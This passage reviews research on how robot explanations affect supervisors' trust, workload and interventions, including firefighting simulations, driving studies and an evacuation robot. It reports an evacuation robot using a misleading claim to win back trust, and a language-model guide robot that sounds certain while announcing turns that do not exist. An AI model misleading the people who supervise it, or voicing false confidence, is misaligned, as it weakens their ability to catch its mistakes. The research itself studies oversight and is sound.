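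When the explanation named the feature, people mostly reported emphasising it. They also seemed to pay less attention to the other features, which varied more. People who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem. The explanation did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot's movement, partly because it gave them something concrete to correct.

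The robot can ask only about features on its list. If the list includes the distance to people but not their height, the robot may ask how far away to stay, but it will not ask whether to keep the same distance from a child.

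## Effects on a supervisor's trust, workload and decisions to intervene

An operator who supervises a robot has to decide, often within seconds, whether to intervene. Explanations that raise trust and reduce the number of interventions are an improvement only if the robot was right. For example, if a delivery robot is about to pass too close to a child and a convincing explanation persuades the operator not to stop it, the operator would have done better without the explanation.

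Imagine that the robot makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and that operators supervise it under three conditions:

| Explanation | Steps in when the robot is wrong (of 20) | Steps in when the robot is right (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Reassuring | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Informative | 16 | 10 | 26 |

With the reassuring explanation, operators intervene half as often as they do with no explanation, but they miss 15 of the 20 mistakes instead of 10. With the informative explanation, they intervene as often as with no explanation but miss only 4 mistakes. Researchers who counted only interventions would choose the reassuring explanation, even though operators miss the most mistakes with it.

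A simple measure of calibration is the difference between two rates:

P(steps in | robot wrong) − P(steps in | robot right)

The measure is 0.30 without an explanation, 0.15 with the reassuring one and 0.68 with the informative one. To calculate it, researchers need a robot that makes mistakes and must know which decisions are mistakes. They also need to record what people do at each decision, because a single trust rating at the end mixes the robot's good and bad decisions together. The explanations of the mistakes should be ones the robot would produce, since researchers who write them by hand can make a mistake as easy or as hard to spot as they like. The measure also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although failing to prevent a collision usually does more harm than stopping the robot unnecessarily.

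### Trust in robots that behave sensibly

Winikoff tested the explanations from his goal-plan trees on people recruited online. He excluded 30 of the 161 responses for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read only what the robot did.

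The table shows the median trust in each robot on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Contrastive | 3.50 | 3.67 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the two medians for full explanations are swapped. People trusted both robots significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly different trust from no explanation. Contrastive explanations may therefore help mostly by avoiding the harm done by long ones.

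Participants also said whether they believed the robot had done what it should. People given full explanations were significantly less positive than people given none in two scenarios, one where a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and one where a drone flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce confidence.

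At the end, all participants compared the full and contrastive explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two pancake scenarios and had no significant preference in the last two drone scenarios. They preferred the full one in the spatula and charging scenarios, the only two where full explanations had lowered belief that the robot was right. A developer who only asked users which explanation they liked would have missed this drop in belief.

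Winikoff suggests that the preference in the spatula scenario came from the mismatched foil, which was throwing the pancake rather than waiting. Yet participants given contrastive explanations still trusted the pancake robot more when they rated their trust straight after this scenario, so the badly chosen foil apparently did not cancel the overall effect.

It is less clear that the contrast itself raised trust. None of the contrastive answers about pancakes named a foil, so they looked to participants like short explanations that gave only a reason. In one scenario, the contrastive answer was that the robot had no mixer. The full answer added that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which participants already knew. A short answer that chose its reason some other way might have raised trust just as much. The full explanations in the last two drone scenarios also misstated the drone's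 task as guiding a first responder, when it was delivering supplies. This error may have lowered trust in the drone.

Both robots behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate, but the experiment could not show whether trust would fall if a robot behaved badly. Participants' general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). Winikoff expected shorter explanations to take less mental effort but did not measure workload.

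### Adding a contrast to a feature attribution

Wu's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, compares a feature attribution alone with the same attribution plus a contrast. Two groups of 20 students supervised a simulated robot as it searched 14 offices, some of them on fire, for 11 injured people.

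The robot faced decisions such as whether to rescue a victim or put out the fire first. For each decision, it estimated moral sensitivity, a score for how ethically delicate the decision is. If the score was below a fixed threshold, the robot decided itself. Otherwise it left the decision to the student. Students could also take over decisions that the robot had kept.

Both groups saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the score. The contrastive group also saw a nearby set of feature values that would have put the score on the other side of the threshold. This is closer to a counterfactual than to a contrastive explanation because it describes a different situation. The foil was also about who should decide, so a student could not have learned from it why the robot rescued someone before fighting the fire.

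| Measure | Attribution only | Attribution and contrast | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's capacity (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 | 0.029 |
| Trust in the robot's morality (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 | 0.97 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.092 |

Wu reports in the abstract that the contrastive group had lower satisfaction and a lower disagreement rate, and suggests that the students may have understood the robot better. Neither difference was significant, and Wu did not test understanding.

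The result for capacity trust is also weaker than it looks. The reported figures match a one-sided test for paired measurements, although the two groups had different people in them. An ordinary two-sided comparison of the averages gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both capacity trust and satisfaction, so the evidence that the contrast raised trust is about as strong as the evidence that it lowered students' satisfaction.

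Wu did not check whether students were right to disagree with the robot. The drop in the disagreement rate from 6% to 1.6% might mean that students understood the robot's good decisions, or that they stopped questioning its bad ones. None of the students was a firefighter, and Wu points out that an experienced firefighter might distrust the robot for the same reasons that led students to trust it.

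### Explaining consequences to a supervisor

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) examined overrides more closely, using a similar simulation they developed with the Rotterdam fire brigade. Each of the 72 participants supervised two robots, one more autonomous than the other. One group saw only the situation, the options, the moral sensitivity score and who would decide. A second group also saw a feature attribution based on SHAP, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

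The robots calculated moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, with formulas fitted to people's ratings. For the decision whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise T and D are 0. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the score is 4.47. The less autonomous robot handed every decision scoring above 3.5 to the supervisor, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous robot handed over only decisions scoring above 5.0, so it would make this one itself.

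Verhagen and colleagues needed a standard for judging when a supervisor should take over. They had asked 54 people how comfortable they would be if a robot made such decisions, and found that comfort turned negative at a score of about 4.2. With the more autonomous robot, they therefore counted three kinds of error:

- A missed intervention, if the supervisor left the robot a decision with a score of 4.2 or more.
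- An inefficient intervention, if the supervisor took over a decision with a lower score.
- An inappropriate intervention, if the supervisor gave the robot a decision with a score above 5.0.

The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the robots' capacity or morality, but participants who read about consequences overrode the robots significantly more often than either those who saw feature attributions or those who saw no additional information. The latter two groups did not differ significantly. In the Bonn study of outlined obstacles, the display also did not significantly change trust.

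The extra overrides seem to have been made when they were warranted. With the more autonomous robot, people who read about consequences took over more often as the score rose above 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such trend. Verhagen and colleagues see this as a sign of better calibrated trust. However, they plotted this pattern without testing it statistically, and their overall measure of human control did not differ significantly between the explanations.

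The standard of 4.2 also reflects people's comfort with a robot deciding rather than the quality of the robot's decisions. A supervisor could take over every delicate decision and make worse choices than the robot would have. Participants rescued most or all of the victims whichever explanation they saw, so there is no evidence that the additional overrides saved anyone.

Most supervisors did not follow the standard anyway. Across all explanations, supervisors took over only 27% of the decisions at or above 4.2 that the more autonomous robot had kept. Only 53% of supervisors noticed a difference between the robots, although one handed over 71% of its decisions and the other 19%. Explaining single decisions may therefore not be enough to show supervisors how much they have delegated.

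The study had no contrastive condition, which Verhagen and colleagues suggest for future work. But it listed the consequences of both options, so people could compare the robot's choice with the alternative. An equivalent list for the corridor would state that slowing down might delay the linen, and that steering round the nurse might leave the robot stuck beside the trolley. An operator can use this to decide whether to step in, whereas a score for each lidar reading does not show what would happen next.

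### Explanations that reveal mistakes

An explanation can also help people notice that a robot has misperceived something, although this may be unpleasant. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator as passengers of an autonomous car that explained its actions aloud. Some explanations used vague terms such as "vehicle", which hid what the car had perceived. Others used specific terms such as "cyclist", which revealed when the car had misidentified something.

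People given specific explanations felt less safe and more anxious when the car made many perception errors than when it made few. That reaction is appropriate if the errors are dangerous. But some errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, may not affect how the car should drive, and an anxious supervisor might take over unnecessarily. Researchers would have to separate harmless errors from dangerous ones to find out whether people's anxiety matched the danger.

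Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that vague explanations that hid errors made people feel less safe, but they report in the introduction that specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety. Passengers' wish to take over did differ significantly between vague explanations and specific ones that revealed many errors. Passengers could not act on that wish, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have intervened at the right moments.

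Drivers' preferences can be a poor guide to which explanations make driving safest. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) describes a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which the car announced its actions, the reasons for them, or both. Drivers performed poorly when they heard only the action, such as "The car is braking". They did better with only the reason, such as "Pedestrians ahead", which they preferred. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so a designer who relied on ratings would choose the reason alone and give up some safety.

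Contrastive explanations may help people work out who was responsible for an accident. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, compared several kinds of explanation of an autonomous car's behaviour in a study with 101 people. According to Winikoff's summary, people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people given ordinary answers to why-questions. Their understanding was not significantly better. *Towards Accountability* reports that the kind of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. A hospital manager might therefore find a contrastive explanation useful when investigating why a robot hit a trolley, but this is a different task from stopping the robot in time.

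### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to a proper test of calibrated trust, because their adviser was sometimes wrong and they recorded what people did. They asked 286 people everyday multiple-choice questions, such as which season would suit a hiker with certain preferences, and showed advice beside a picture of a small humanoid robot. In the main part of the experiment, 5 of the 14 suggestions were wrong. Participants saw the correct answer after each question.

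The study tested seven kinds of explanation and included a group that received none. One kind was a table of feature scores. Another, called counterfactual, gave a foil (the second most likely answer) and a counterfactual statement of what would have to change to make that answer the best one.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's trust, the number of correct answers they gave, or how often they accepted correct advice or wrong advice. The counterfactual explanations did seem clearer, averaging 177 points on a questionnaire about how well people could understand and use the explanations, compared with 167 for feature scores and 158 for no explanation. Only the counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher than no explanation.

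Silva and colleagues' comparison between the groups showed no improvement in performance, although they write that explainability "significantly improves performance". They base that claim on a weak positive correlation (0.15) between the scores people gave on this questionnaire and the number of questions they answered correctly. The group comparison is better evidence about what the explanations did, because people who do well at a task may find the explanations easier to follow.

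The same correlation was much higher for trust, at 0.56, so people who found the adviser easier to understand tended to trust it more. But no kind of explanation helped people tell its good advice from its bad.

People sometimes accepted suggestions that they disagreed with. When asked separately about wrong suggestions, participants in five of the eight groups disagreed on average, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted such suggestions. Agreement was higher with decision trees, which present the robot's reasoning as a series of yes-or-no checks, than with feature scores. Silva and colleagues warn that explanations might increase reliance on wrong advice, but participants' choices did not show this.

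The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and each explanation of a wrong answer supported that answer, so people had to use their own knowledge to notice the mistake. A faithful explanation of a real robot's behaviour might contain a clue, such as a high score for a reflection on the floor, but the experiment cannot show whether people would notice such a clue. Answering questions about hiking also puts far less pressure on people than supervising a machine that is moving towards someone.

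### Explanations without information

People may respond to being given an explanation, whatever it contains. Researchers can check for this by giving one group a placebo explanation that looks real but carries no information. If a real explanation does no better than the placebo, its content has not helped.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random feature scores as a placebo. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. Some participants saw SHAP scores, others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions (two kinds of simple linear model), and the rest saw random scores, all in charts of the same design. The table shows how often people chose the better model.

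| Scores | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time, and people who saw random scores were right 60.2% of the time. The SHAP scores themselves can therefore account for only about 9 of the almost 20 percentage points by which the first group beat guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many people picked the model with the lower error on the displayed example, which was the right choice in 6 of the 10 examples. With 19 features, where that strategy would work only half the time, people who saw SHAP scores did about 3 points better than those who saw random scores.

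A similar control would work for robot displays. In the corridor, one group of operators could see outlines whose width represents the robot's real attribution scores, and another could see outlines of random width. If both groups trusted the robot equally and intervened at the same moments, the operators would be responding to the presence of outlines rather than to the scores.

Uninformative messages might also persuade people to follow a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had online participants move through a simulated office. A robot first led them to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. When an emergency began, the robot pointed to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. The robot asked participants to follow it and, in some groups, gave a reason.

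| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Request to follow | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| Request, "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Request, "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

Nayyar and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations increase the tendency to follow the robot even if they are uninformative. The results were in that direction, but only the last two messages differed significantly from no message. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the effect of uninformative messages needs more research. The group without a message came from an earlier experiment, so it may have differed in other ways.

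The most persuasive message was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. Participants could not check the claim, and they had already seen the robot lose its way. An explanation can therefore restore people's trust in an unreliable robot without giving them a good reason for it. But because both exits were equally good, the experiment could not show whether people would follow the robot when they should stay with the crowd.

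### When to explain and how much

Explanations take time to read or hear. In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared the message about the closest exit with a much longer one that also described the emergency and how the robot knew the exits. The long message did not persuade more people (39% followed it, compared with 42% for the shorter one), and it slowed the evacuation by about 7.5 seconds. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for the delay, but the test statistic reported with it corresponds to about 0.05.

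The delay matters less when nothing urgent is happening. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people took with and without explanations. In the firefighting simulation, Verhagen and colleagues scored human control as the lowest of several measures. The measure of how well people felt able to keep an overview and cope with the time pressure was the lowest in 24% of cases with explanations of consequences, compared with about 16% in each of the other groups. The explanations that led people to step in more may therefore also have been more demanding. The four ship's officers who tested explanations of avoidance manoeuvres likewise suggested that the explanations increased workload, probably because there was more to read.

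A robot could reduce this burden by explaining only what surprises the operator. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people short written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, a user asks the robot to put cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

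Each additional point on the surprise rating multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the regression used the raw ratings, the chance of wanting an explanation was about 42% at a rating of 1 and 89% at a rating of 3. The analysis apparently treated the 120 answers from 33 participants as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

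Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. Those that stated only the circumstances behind the surprising action, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, had the highest average rating, 4.4 out of 5. Explanations that also mentioned an unnecessary action averaged 4.1, long lists of the robot's beliefs 3.9, and long lists of its intentions 3.3. Statements of the overall goal averaged only 1.6. The user in the kitchen already knew the goal, unlike the people watching cars in the study by Gyevnar and colleagues, which may explain why those people preferred explanations that gave a purpose.

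Wang and colleagues wrote a program based on the result. It keeps a list of the actions a user would expect after each action, and explains any action not on the list. It then adds that action to the list so that the user does not hear the same explanation again. For example, the delivery robot might explain why it is slowing down the first time it does so behind a nurse, but not the next time.

Explaining only surprising behaviour would save the operator time, but behaviour can be wrong without being surprising. A robot that always passes children too closely may surprise nobody, and the program would give no explanation just when the operator should step in. It would also stop explaining a repeated fault after the first time. A supervisor may need explanations of risky decisions as well as surprising ones.

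How much to explain also depends on the user. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot guide dog on 12 people. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. A language model produced spoken messages of up to eight words in three versions:

- Obstacles only, every three seconds.
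- Obstacles and the planned path, every three seconds.
- Obstacles and the planned path, every two seconds, based on a longer series of camera images.

Participants were most satisfied with messages about obstacles and the path every three seconds, with an average satisfaction of 3.74 out of 5. Satisfaction was significantly lower when messages came every two seconds (3.26). It was also lower when messages covered only obstacles (3.30), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was higher with messages every three seconds than every two (3.81 against 3.49), but this difference was also not significant after correction. The two-second version also used more images, so the study cannot show whether participants disliked its frequency or something about its content.

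Sighted participants found the frequent messages excessive, while the two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Young and colleagues suggest that these two needed regular updates in an unfamiliar place. The two also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, which one of them found hard to picture while walking. These findings need further research because they come from only two people, but they suggest that tests on sighted people in eye masks could lead a designer to give blind users too little information.

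Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite. One said "it wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and it did not detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. A sighted participant noticed a mismatch between the robot's words and its movements and became less satisfied with its comments. If the robot had told users when it was unsure, they might have rated it lower, but they would have had a better idea of when to slow down and check for themselves.
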